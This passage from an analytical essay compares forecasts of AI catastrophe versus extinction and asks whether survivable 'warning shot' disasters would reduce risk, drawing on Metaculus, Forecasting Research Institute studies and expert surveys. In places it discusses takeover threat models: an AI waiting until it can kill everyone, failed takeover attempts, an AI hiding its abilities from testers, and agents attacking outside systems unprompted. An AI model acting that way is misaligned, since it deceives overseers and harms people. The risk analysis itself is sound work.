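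The superforecasters' 5% for this step may understate their own views. When Good Judgment asked them directly for the overall probability, they gave 1%, five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their medians. The direct answer implies that about 10% of trillion-dollar failures would end in existential catastrophe, compared with about 2% for the multiplied figure.

### Metaculus's linked questions

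The Metaculus figures come from a chain of questions that a user named Tamay started in 2018. The first, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), covers a fall of that size within any five years, from any cause. The pooled forecast was 35% in August 2025. A second question, in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, is whether such a catastrophe would be due to AI. By about the middle of 2026, that forecast was 25%, from 468 people. A third is whether an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% or more, and the forecast at that time was 30%, from 329 people.

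Multiplying the three gives an 8.8% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 2.6% chance of one that reaches 95%. These are quite close to the tournament experts' 12% and 3%, but the Metaculus numbers have changed a lot. The forecast for the last step in Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* was 68% in October 2024. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a forum post from around the start of 2025, reported 50%.

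| | Population falls by a tenth | AI is the cause | AI catastrophe reaches 95% | Implied AI catastrophe | Implied 95% fall due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 11.1% | 7.5% |
| Around the start of 2025 | 33% | 40% | 50% | 13.2% | 6.6% |
| Around mid-2026 | 35% (August 2025) | 25% | 30% | 8.8% | 2.6% |

In October 2024, Metaculus users thought that about two thirds of AI catastrophes would kill nearly everyone. The reassuring inference assumes that most AI catastrophes would leave humanity alive, which was doubtful on those numbers. By August 2025 the forecast had fallen to 22%, which made the assumption look safe.

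This swing may reflect new respondents rather than anything learned about AI. About a hundred more people had answered by 2026. Opinion was also deeply split around the start of 2025, when the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 87.5%. With opinion so divided, a modest number of newcomers can move the median a long way.

*Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the series' author, explains that the 95% fall must come from an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years and at least 95% within twenty-five. A disaster that kills a tenth by 2040 and nearly everyone by 2060 can therefore count as one event, even if people had plenty of time to respond in between. Near extinction in this sense could also leave about 400 million people alive, which is 5% of today's population and more than now live in the United States.

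Even so, Metaculus users have repeatedly thought AI more likely than nuclear war or biological threats to go that far once it has caused a catastrophe. But in August 2025, Tamay's catch-all question about any "other risk" stood at 23.9%, slightly above AI's 22%. In an online exchange about earlier figures, one forecaster started from a 9.7% chance that AI would kill over 10% of humanity and a 7.5% chance that it would kill over 95%, and assumed a 6% chance that it would kill everyone. Another commenter suggested that AI might have the highest ratio of extinction to "major carnage" of any risk. The forecaster replied that the AI figure rested partly on intuition about how AI risks "scale", and that the Metaculus forecasts for nuclear war and biological threats dropped much more steeply between 10% and 95% of humanity killed.

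The figures in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* for September 2023 fit that description. For AI, the 95% forecast was 55% of the catastrophe forecast, compared with 5% for biotechnology and 2% for nuclear war. The tournament's superforecasters also gave AI a much higher share than nuclear war or engineered pathogens. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on one website, but the size of AI's share is much less certain.

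Readers of that post raised problems with combining the questions. Different people answer each one, so the product may not match anyone's beliefs. Forecasters also have an incentive to predict survival, since nobody could collect points after an extinction. One reader thought this would hardly matter for a date by which most users will be dead anyway. Only 44 people answered Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, where the median was 1% and the mean 19.1%. A few very high forecasts must account for most of that difference.

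### Order, separateness and the response in between

Metaculus has also asked for dates. *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019) had a median date of June 2036. *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) had a median of March 2046 for the death of the last human. The medians are about ten years apart, but this doesn't necessarily mean people would have ten years between the catastrophe and extinction, because the two forecasts are conditional on different events.

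But the two dates refer to different sets of futures. Suppose seven in ten AI catastrophes are survivable and happen around 2036, while the other three are sudden extinctions around 2046. The medians would be about the same as those forecast, yet the extinctions would come without any warning. To estimate the time between the two disasters, forecasters would have to give both dates for the same futures and say whether the first disaster had ended before the second began.

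The linked questions also leave out earlier disasters of other kinds. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports a 44% forecast on Manifold, a prediction market, that an AI-related disaster will kill a million people or do a trillion dollars of damage before 2070. Carlsmith's corresponding figure is 13.5%, partly because he counts only damage done by power-seeking AI systems. An accident or an AI-assisted terrorist attack could come years before a takeover and frighten governments into action, but neither would count as a lesser disaster in his chain.

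Both sets of forecasts also combine how a disaster would grow with what people would do about it. Carlsmith's 40% could mean that four in ten trillion-dollar failures are unstoppable and the rest would die down on their own, so a better response would achieve almost nothing. It could also mean that nearly all of them would grow if nobody resisted, but resistance would succeed six times in ten, so preparation would help a great deal. Neel Nanda, one of the reviewers, recommended making warning shots an explicit variable. Without that, nobody can tell how much of Carlsmith's 5% depends on whether people get a warning and how much depends on whether they act on it.

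## Two studies that asked what a warning event would do to the risk

The Forecasting Research Institute ran two studies, besides its 2022 tournament, that included the explicit warning step Carlsmith's chain lacks. Its researchers described a harmful AI event, asked forecasters how likely it was, and then asked how likely the worst outcome would be if the event happened.

In most cases the event raised the forecast. But a disaster can both reveal a danger and reduce it, and a single forecast combines the two effects. A survivable disaster could therefore still help protect humanity even if it raises the forecast.

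### The 2023 collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of organised argument between 11 people who were "concerned" about AI and 11 "skeptics". Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were subject experts. All 11 skeptics had taken part in the tournament and put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to give figures above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned participants.

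The groups debated on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls during April and May 2023. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but the skeptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell only from 25% to 20%.

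An existential catastrophe here meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The collapse had to begin before 2100 and keep world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, throughout. A disaster that killed seven billion people would not count if the survivors' descendants rebuilt within a few centuries.

The participants' main task was to find events before 2030 that would change their minds about the risk. They had about ten minutes for each of 33 quick questions and about an hour for each of four longer ones. For every event, they estimated the chance that it would happen and the chance of existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers used those estimates and the participant's overall forecast to calculate the risk if the event did not happen.

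If the overall risk is *r*, the chance of the event is *p* and the risk after it is *a*, then the risk without it is (*r* − *pa*) / (1 − *p*). For example, someone with an overall forecast of 25% might give an event a 20% chance and expect a 35% risk after it. Futures with the event then contribute 7 of the 25 percentage points, and the other 18 come from the 80% of futures without it, where the risk is 22.5%.

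### What counted as a warning, and what it did to the forecasts

The "Warning shot" question was about an AI system causing more than 10,000 deaths, or more than $10 billion of damage, within three days. "Escalating warning shots" required two events. One had to kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. Another, within three years of it, had to kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $10 billion of damage, also within three days. Participants answered the escalation question in both the ten-minute and one-hour formats.

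These events are far smaller than the disasters in the tournament's questions. Ten thousand deaths is 1/80,000 of the tournament's 800 million, and $10 billion is about a sixteenth of the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The questions also counted only harm, so an event could qualify even if nobody learned anything from it.

The table gives each group's medians. "Risk" is the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100.

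| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot | Concerned | 17% | 32% | 22% |
| Warning shot | Skeptics | 3% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots (ten minutes) | Concerned | 9% | 37% | 23% |
| Escalating warning shots (ten minutes) | Skeptics | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots (one hour) | Concerned | 5% | 17% | 23% |
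| Escalating warning shots (one hour) | Skeptics | 0.25% | 1.30% | 0.10% |

A single warning shot would raise the concerned group's median risk forecast by about ten points, and seven of the eight who answered would become more worried. Five of eight skeptics would also become more worried, and two would become less worried. The ten-minute question about escalation produced a similar pattern. When the concerned group had an hour to answer, however, its median fell to 17%, six points below its forecast for a world with no escalation.

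The skeptics reacted more strongly in the longer version, where their median rose thirteenfold. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that skeptics tended to think AI was unlikely to do great harm by 2030 and that society would respond well to early signs of trouble. Escalation would contradict both views, since a second, larger disaster within three years suggests that people failed to deal with the first.

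One skeptic, whom the study calls Blake, reasoned this way about an AI caught grabbing resources. He wrote that a limited warning "could decrease risk if it raised enough of an alarm", but that harm that continued or grew would make him more worried. Another, called James, compared humanity to an immune system that reacts to an infection, and said that for him to raise his forecast, "it's not sufficient that an AI does something bad".

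The probabilities each group gave these events suggest how much it trusts that immune system. Apart from borderline cases, any future with escalation also contains a disaster large enough to count as a warning shot, so dividing the median probability of escalation by the median probability of a warning shot estimates the share of warning-shot futures that also contain escalation. By this estimate, the concerned group expected escalation in roughly three to five of every ten such futures, and the skeptics in fewer than one in ten.

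The two sides would remain far apart even after AI had caused two escalating disasters, the second of which might have killed 100,000 people. The median skeptic would then put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1.3%, while the median concerned participant would put it at 23% if no such disaster had happened. This is discouraging for people who hope a disaster will settle the argument about AI risk, because these participants had spent weeks studying each other's reasons and would still interpret the same event very differently.

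Forecasters would learn even less from a few years without a warning shot. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much a forecaster could expect to learn from the answer to each question, as a percentage of what they would learn from knowing for certain whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe. For the single warning shot, the median was 0.41% in the concerned group and 0.01% among skeptics. These figures are low because the event is unlikely and its absence would hardly change anyone's forecast.

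### Why the longer question gave the opposite answer

The two versions of the escalation question had the same thresholds, but the longer one included clarifications. The organisers explained that AI drones in the war in Ukraine would not count, because similar violence could have happened without AI. A terrorist who used AI to build a far deadlier bioweapon would count, and an AI that did harm autonomously would too. A later note excluded purely financial losses, such as a fall in a company's share price.

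These notes could have moved the two groups in opposite directions. A concerned participant who had first imagined an AI attacking people would also have to consider terrorism, which reveals less about whether AI systems will turn on humanity. A skeptic who had first imagined a stock-market crash would have to consider something worse. This explanation would fit the results, although the study can't confirm it.

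Chance is at least as good an explanation. Eight concerned participants answered the short version and seven the long one. In the long version, three would become more worried and four less worried, so one person changing sides would have reversed the majority. Their forecasts also varied widely, with one participant putting the risk after escalation at 90% and another at 6%. The median of 17% is therefore a poor summary of the group's views, as Rosenberg and colleagues caution.

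The extra time may have mattered too. With an hour instead of ten minutes, a forecaster might consider what governments would do about an AI that had killed 100,000 people, and not just the obvious point that it must be dangerous. The researchers later said that the concerned group's lower forecast was mostly due to the reaction such disasters would provoke, which supports this explanation. But they also list the reversal among their reasons to doubt that such conditional forecasts are robust.

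The two answers suggest that people who knew the subject well had no settled view on whether escalating disasters would leave humanity in more or less danger. It would be a mistake to treat the one-hour answer as the group's real opinion and the ten-minute answer as a slip.

### Where each group puts the bad outcomes

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked everyone to divide possible futures by severity. The table lists the bad outcomes by 2100. "Very low quality of life" means people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10 on average. The figure for 2020–2022 was about 5.7.

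| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI, or people using it, cuts the population below half its 2023 level, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Very low quality of life, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
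| Very low quality of life, mainly because of AI acting without human direction | 1% | 2.5% |

The skeptics' medians add up to about 7.6%, of which extinction makes up 0.06 percentage points, or less than a hundredth. The concerned group's add up to 23.5%, with 15.5 points for extinction. When the researchers asked directly for the chance of any of these outcomes, the skeptics again gave 7.6%, but the concerned group gave 35%. Extinction therefore makes up 44% to 66% of the risk the concerned group forecast, depending on the total.

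The contrast is clearer if we compare only the outcomes in which huge numbers of people die. The skeptics thought AI was about 17 times as likely to halve the population without extinction as to cause extinction. The concerned group thought extinction was three times as likely as a halving that left survivors.

A separate question about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years gave a similar result. The concerned group's median was 32%, somewhat above its initial 25% for existential catastrophe. The skeptics' median was 1%, ten times their initial 0.1%.

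The relative gap between forecasts of a vast disaster and of an existential catastrophe was widest among the least worried participants. In percentage points, it was wider among the concerned participants, at 7 points against 0.9. Someone who takes comfort from the ratio is relying on a belief held mostly by people who already forecast a low risk of extinction. The concerned participants expected most disasters that would kill 60% of humanity to be existential catastrophes, which leaves a much smaller share that would be survivable.

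Some of the skeptics' other bad outcomes also wouldn't serve as warnings. Most of their 7.6% is misery without mass death. The survey's example of misuse is a global surveillance state, which would leave people little freedom to act on what they had learned.

In the project's forum, participants argued about why their ratios differed so much. Pascal, a concerned participant, thought that an AI able to kill 60% of people would be clever enough to wait until it could kill everyone, which would make a partial catastrophe unlikely. Ike, a skeptic, agreed with the tournament teams that the last survivors would not be worth hunting down.

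Kim, another skeptic, argued that a very powerful AI has little need to exterminate humanity, while a weaker one has more reason to try but is more likely to fail. If so, the most likely attempts are the ones people might survive. This is one of the few arguments in either study for expecting a failed takeover before a successful one, though a failed attempt could still kill billions.

Other skeptics were thinking of disasters that involved no hostile AI. Hank thought deaths on that scale were four to five times as likely as extinction, and gave the example of a genetic change to a major crop such as rice going wrong. Dean, another skeptic, saw a smaller gap, giving 2.1% for the lesser disaster and 1.5% for the greater.

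The skeptics also expected events to move more slowly. The median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Their forecasts of a bad outcome over a thousand years were much closer, at 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group, but the concerned group placed most of that risk before 2100. Skeptics took seriously a future in which AI causes civilisation to collapse, humanity recovers, and people then control AI or choose not to build it. This is almost exactly the hopeful story about warning shots, and it is much more plausible if it has centuries in which to happen.

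### A different kind of warning

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its other study from May 2022 to October 2023 and published it in 2024. It tested "conditional trees", a method for finding the questions whose answers would be most informative about a distant risk. Forecasters estimate how likely an event is, then how the final risk would change if it did or did not happen, and the events become the branches of a tree.

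One branch was a warning before 2030 that the researchers called "administrative disempowerment", which was about people losing administrative power to AI rather than deaths or property damage. The experts' answers implied that extinction was more than twice as likely with this warning as without it.

That result surprised Will Aldred, who questioned the researchers online about their summary. He accepted that a warning would probably mean AI was more dangerous than people had thought. But it could also push AI companies, governments and the public to take the danger seriously, and he thought it was far from obvious which effect would be larger. He suggested that the experts might have expected a weak reaction, or might not have considered one.

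The researchers replied that only four to six experts had forecast each branch, so nobody should read much into a single number. They also thought the kind of warning might matter, since a loss of administrative power might not provoke the reaction that mass deaths would, or might be particularly hard to reverse.

The researchers then pointed to the 2023 collaboration, whose concerned participants overlapped substantially with the tree study's experts. That group had lowered its forecast when it assumed escalating disasters, mostly for the reason Aldred gave. The researchers said the difference might come from the type of event, or merely from which few people happened to get the question about administrative disempowerment.

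The reply is candid, but it leaves the two results almost impossible to compare. It mentions only the collaboration's one-hour answer, while the same group's ten-minute answer had gone up, as the experts' did in the tree study. The type of warning may well matter, but two small groups and one reversal aren't enough to establish that.

The tree study also included an event in which AI caused large-scale deaths and the response was ineffectual. The superforecasters rated it more informative than the warning about administrative disempowerment. This makes sense, since a disaster alone doesn't show whether people will learn from it. If they fail to, a forecaster learns something about both the danger and humanity's ability to deal with it.

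### How a helpful warning can raise the forecast

Aldred's question can be answered without assuming anything unusual about the experts. A forecast made after an event reflects both what the event reveals about the world (its evidential effect) and what people do because of it (its causal effect). One effect can raise the forecast risk while the other lowers it.

Suppose the world is either dangerous, with a 60% chance that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe, or safe, with no chance of one. A forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that she lives in the dangerous world. A warning event has a 40% chance of happening in the dangerous world and a 5% chance in the safe one. If one happens in the dangerous world, people respond, and the risk there falls from 60% to 40%.

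Out of 1,000 futures, 300 are dangerous and 700 are safe. The warning happens in 120 of the dangerous ones and 35 of the safe ones.

| Out of 1,000 futures | Dangerous world | Safe world | Existential catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a warning | 120 | 35 | 48 | 31% |
| Without a warning | 180 | 665 | 108 | 13% |

The forecaster should put the risk at 31% after a warning and 13% without one. The risk is more than twice as high after a warning, as it was in the tree study, even though every warning in the example makes people safer or leaves them as safe as before.

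If people ignored the warning, catastrophe would follow in 72 of the 155 futures that contain one, or 46%. The information from the warning therefore raises the forecast from 13% to 46%, and people's response lowers it to 31%. Across all 1,000 futures, responding to warnings prevents 24 catastrophes, reducing the total from 180 to 156. Comparing the 31% with the 13% would not reveal this reduction.

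The forecast after a warning would fall below 13% only if people responded by cutting the risk in the dangerous world from 60% to under 17%. A forecaster could therefore believe, without contradiction, that the response to a warning would remove two thirds of the danger and still be more worried after seeing one.

In the example, warnings help whenever they occur in the dangerous world, but they occur in only 40% of that world's futures. As a result, 108 of the 156 catastrophes, more than two thirds, happen without a warning.

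Rosenberg and colleagues recognised that their prompt, which asked for the risk conditional on the event, allowed participants to estimate either the effect of the event alone or the risk in the sort of world where it happens. They concluded from the written explanations that most people estimated the risk in that sort of world. They therefore say that they can't tell whether participants thought a given event would be good or bad in itself. Their example is a new set of AI regulations, which might reduce the risk but also be a sign that AI had become frightening enough for governments to act.

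The same ambiguity applies when a forecast falls. The concerned group's 17% after escalation might mean that disasters would provoke a strong response, which would lower the risk. It might also mean that disasters would be evidence that the risk was already lower than the group had thought, for instance because dangerous AI systems tend to fail early and in public.

One of the concerned participants, Ume, reasoned in the second way about a different event: independent testers finding that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Most people who answered would have been more alarmed by that finding, but Ume would have lowered the risk estimate from 60% to 3%. Ume thought a capable AI with hostile aims would probably not reveal its abilities to testers, so one that did was probably on humanity's side. Another participant, Riley, thought the finding would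 make a good policy response more likely but would also mean that dangerous AI was closer. "I don't know how it all washes out", Riley wrote.

Some other questions give a rough idea of how much a good response would lower the risk. The concerned group's median risk estimate was 9% if countries agreed to and enforced a pause in AI research of at least six months by 2030, and about 22% if they did not. It was 18% if the US government adopted at least five of twelve proposed AI policies, and 28% otherwise. All 11 concerned participants would have been less worried in a world with those policies.

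These comparisons have the same weakness as the others, because a world whose governments can agree to a pause is probably better run in other ways too. But they suggest that a warning could have a large causal effect if it led to that kind of response. The group gave the pause only a 5% chance and the policies 36%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. It would also leave less time to act on a warning.

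The 2023 collaboration was a small, unplanned test of how people change their minds in practice. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, and politicians and the public were paying much more attention to AI. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of them cited the policy response as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely.

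Yet when the researchers asked about particular policies, concerned participants often expected these to change their forecasts very little. The researchers note that this seems inconsistent. If people underestimate how much a real response will reassure them, their forecasts of the risk after a warning may be too high. The reaction that changed these three participants' minds also followed a product release, not a disaster.

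## The 2026 expert panel: forecasts of harm far below a tenth of humanity

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI disasters with a threshold of 50 deaths, far lower than the thresholds it had given forecasters in 2023. The forecasts suggest that a survivable AI disaster is more likely than not by 2050. They are much weaker evidence that such a disaster would come before a catastrophe or teach people how to prevent one.

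### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

The question was part of Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group that the institute surveys repeatedly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and the researchers weight the public's answers to match the US population. Few of the experts seem to think superintelligence is imminent. Murphy and colleagues found that the great majority of the panel's early forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

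Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panel members estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

Superforecasters do not usually give the higher figure. In 2022 their forecast of an AI catastrophe was less than a fifth of the AI experts' forecast. The experts on the new panel are a different group, but the contrast suggests that superforecasters doubt whether AI disasters will become enormous, rather than whether they will happen.

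Assuming the event happens, both groups gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

The 2026 question's death threshold is much easier to meet than its damage threshold, because accidents that kill 50 people are far more common than disasters that cost $100 billion. Most qualifying events would therefore probably qualify through deaths. A train crash could count, but a cyberattack that cost $90 billion and killed nobody would not. Compared with the single warning shot in the 2023 collaboration, the 2026 question requires a two-hundredth of the deaths but ten times the damage.

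### Catastrophe forecasts that depend on a scenario

The panel also forecast AI catastrophe, using the same threshold as in 2022, but this time gave separate forecasts for different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' medians.

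| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 62% is unconditional (forecasters gave it for the future as they expect it to go), whereas each catastrophe figure assumes a scenario, so dividing one by the other gives only a rough limit on the panel's gap. Rapid progress would presumably raise the chance of a harmful event above 62%, and that chance can't exceed 100%. In the rapid scenario, the smaller disaster is therefore something like 12 to 20 times as likely as catastrophe by 2050. In the slow scenario, it is at most about 62 times as likely.

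Panel members predicted what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post about the panel's earlier results, points out that this is different from asking how likely the scenario is. The answers therefore don't supply the probabilities needed to weight the scenarios and get a single catastrophe forecast.

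These numbers can be very different. Suppose a forecaster is certain that progress will be slow but expects 30% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. She correctly answers 30%. A reader who uses her answer as a weight will calculate a 2.2% chance of catastrophe by 2050, when her own forecast is 1%. This problem affects anyone who wants to combine the scenarios, although, according to the post, the LEAP team corrected its description of the question and maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

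The institute's account of Wave 9 reports no forecast of extinction, so the gap between catastrophe and extinction forecasts can't be calculated from the panel's results. That still requires older forecasts, such as the 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction that Hadshar reported from the 2022 tournament.

### Seven powers of ten

The new question adds a forecast from the other end of the range of possible disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides a point in between. It reports a survey of AI experts in which catastrophic harm includes any event with more than a million deaths. The table compares the thresholds by how many times multiplying 50 deaths by ten it takes to reach each one.

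| Event | Deaths | Powers of ten above 50 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Harm event, 2026 panel | 50 | 0 |
| Warning shot, 2023 collaboration | 10,000 | 2.3 |
| Second of two escalating warning shots, 2023 collaboration | 100,000 | 3.3 |
| Catastrophic harm, Saeri and colleagues | 1 million | 4.3 |
| AI catastrophe | Over 800 million | 7.2 |
| Extinction | Over 8 billion | 8.2 |

A tenth of humanity is about seven powers of ten larger than 50 people, and all of humanity is one power of ten larger still. The usual comparison between catastrophe and extinction covers only that last power of ten.

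On a linear scale the last step looks much larger, because it contains nine tenths of the people who could die. That scale is right for judging how bad an outcome would be, but poor for thinking about warnings, because disasters that kill 500 people and 500,000 people are both too small to see on it, even though their political effects would be very different. Most disasters that people could survive, investigate and learn from are in the lower seven steps.

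If the chance of a harmful event by 2050 is about 62% and the chance of an AI catastrophe is between 1% and 5%, then the chance of a harmful event without a catastrophe is well over half. The panel's published forecasts don't separate these events by death toll, so they would be the same whether a typical event killed 60 people or 6 million.

This is much better support for expecting a survivable disaster than anything in the 2022 forecasts. But it doesn't establish that the disaster would come *before* a catastrophe, and the panel's timing forecasts give some reason for doubt. If catastrophes are unrelated to earlier, smaller disasters, the experts' medians give a catastrophe in 2031 only about a 16% chance of following an event that met the 50-death threshold. The chance would be about 31% for a catastrophe in 2035 and about 62% for one at the end of 2050.

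A link between the two kinds of disaster would raise these figures. Without such a link, people who expect the worst within ten years have little reason to think even a fairly small disaster will come first.

### Forecasts that already count on a warning

The panel members who expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules had a sensible reason to think catastrophe unlikely, but their forecasts are not evidence that warnings work.

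Two forecasters could both give a 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid, the same as the experts' median, for different reasons. The first thinks the chance would be 40% if nobody changed course, but that there is a three-in-four chance that smaller disasters will lead to rules that prevent the catastrophe. The second thinks that nobody will learn anything from smaller disasters and that the chance was 10% to begin with.

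A forecast that small disasters are likely and catastrophe is unlikely does not show that the small ones will probably protect us. If the forecast came from the first forecaster, a reader who draws that conclusion is treating her assumption as evidence for itself. If it came from the second, the reader is relying on someone who thinks the conclusion is false. The two forecasts would differ only after a disaster. If no useful rules followed it, the first forecaster should raise her estimate towards 40%, while the second should leave his at 10%.

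The institute doesn't estimate how far this reasoning lowered the medians, but the belief behind it is also common outside forecasting. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report a 2026 survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, with 362 responses, mainly from people who work on foreign policy. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make the world's rules for AI more coherent, and only 9% expected minimal effect.

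The same people were pessimistic about how coherent those rules would be by 2035, with a median forecast of 29 on a scale from 0 (complete fragmentation) to 100 (complete coherence). Perhaps they don't expect a serious accident by then, or they expect one to help only a little. The survey measured which way they thought an accident would push governments, which is easier to agree on than how far. More than 60% also thought such an accident would concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands, which might make it easier to control or just leave a few companies and governments with more power.

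### Forecasting with the response held fixed

One way to avoid the circularity is to tell forecasters what response to assume. Saeri and colleagues did this in a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's ratings and reasons, and then revise their own. Their 272 experts completed three rounds in late 2025, rating 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They rated each risk under two scenarios: "business as usual", in which governments and organisations would add no new measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they would make cost-effective efforts.

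The experts rated harm on a five-level scale. The top level, "catastrophic", covered, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, gives the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy as examples of intangible harm. This definition is much broader than the one for AI catastrophe. A stock-market crash could meet it without killing anybody, and so could a dictatorship that used AI to stay in power.

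Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. The table shows four of them.

| Kind of risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

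By these estimates, pragmatic mitigations would remove roughly half of the risk from misaligned AI. This figure is useful for thinking about warnings because it describes what a moderate response might achieve, without assuming that a disaster would prompt one. It is only approximate, because the researchers described the mitigations briefly and different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

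The 24 risks overlap, so their probabilities shouldn't be added together. For example, an attack with a bioweapon that AI helped to design could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the 18 larger risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated and that they did not assess the chance of at least one occurring.

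Even one category of the Delphi forecasts looks high beside the LEAP forecasts. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 16% chance, by 2031, of *any* AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance to catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone, though their deadline was a year earlier and their death threshold was 1 million instead of 50.

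Part of the difference must come from the broader definition and from asking people to assume that nobody takes new precautions. The Delphi figures are averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the LEAP figures are medians. The Delphi experts also specialized in AI risk and rated only the risks they knew about, so they may worry about those risks more than most people in the field do. Nobody can say how much each factor contributes, so the Delphi percentages are best used for comparing one risk or scenario with another.

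### What the likeliest disasters would teach

LEAP members most often expected cyberattacks, or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, to cause a harmful event. Military systems that use AI came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Loss of control, in which an AI system works against the people meant to direct it, is not listed separately, though it could cause several of the others.

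Suppose an AI system that manages a power grid misreads some sensors during a cold spell and cuts off power to a region for three days, killing two hundred people. Investigators would learn a lot about the sensors, the testing and the lack of a manual backup, but almost nothing about whether a more capable AI would try to seize power. This evidence should therefore barely change forecasts of extinction.

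The causal effect could be larger. After the blackout, regulators might require grid operators to keep manual controls, record everything an AI system does and practise switching it off. These measures would also hinder an AI trying to take over the grid, so people could be safer from extinction without being more worried about it. But the operator might instead decide that the AI was not clever enough and replace it with a more capable one.

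What people can learn from a cyberattack depends on who started it. If criminals used AI to shut down a hospital network, people would mainly learn about criminals. If an AI agent attacked the network on its own initiative, as several agents did to outside systems in 2026 with far less harm, the attack would be direct evidence about how well people can control AI agents. The hospital might not know for weeks which had happened.

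Cybercrime could also do enormous harm without any single event that people would recognise as a disaster. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. With rapid AI progress, the median LEAP expert expects losses of $70 billion in 2031 and sees a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. Panel members thought deepfakes and personalised deception would cause much of the increase. A year of fraud on that scale would come close to the panel's damage threshold. But it would not count as an event, because it would consist of a very large number of separate thefts, and it might not shock anyone.

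Some panel members argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If they are right, AI will play some part in most large disasters. AI-related disasters would then be more common, but it would also be easier to argue that AI was not the real cause.

### Restrictions without a disaster

The panel made one forecast about how governments would respond to dangerous AI. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

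Panelists who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model. They took this as a sign that AI was already dangerous enough for governments to act. Panelists who expected a later one thought that voluntary restraint would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

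On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Because Anthropic had already released the models on 9 June, the Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the directive did not count as a restriction on a first release.

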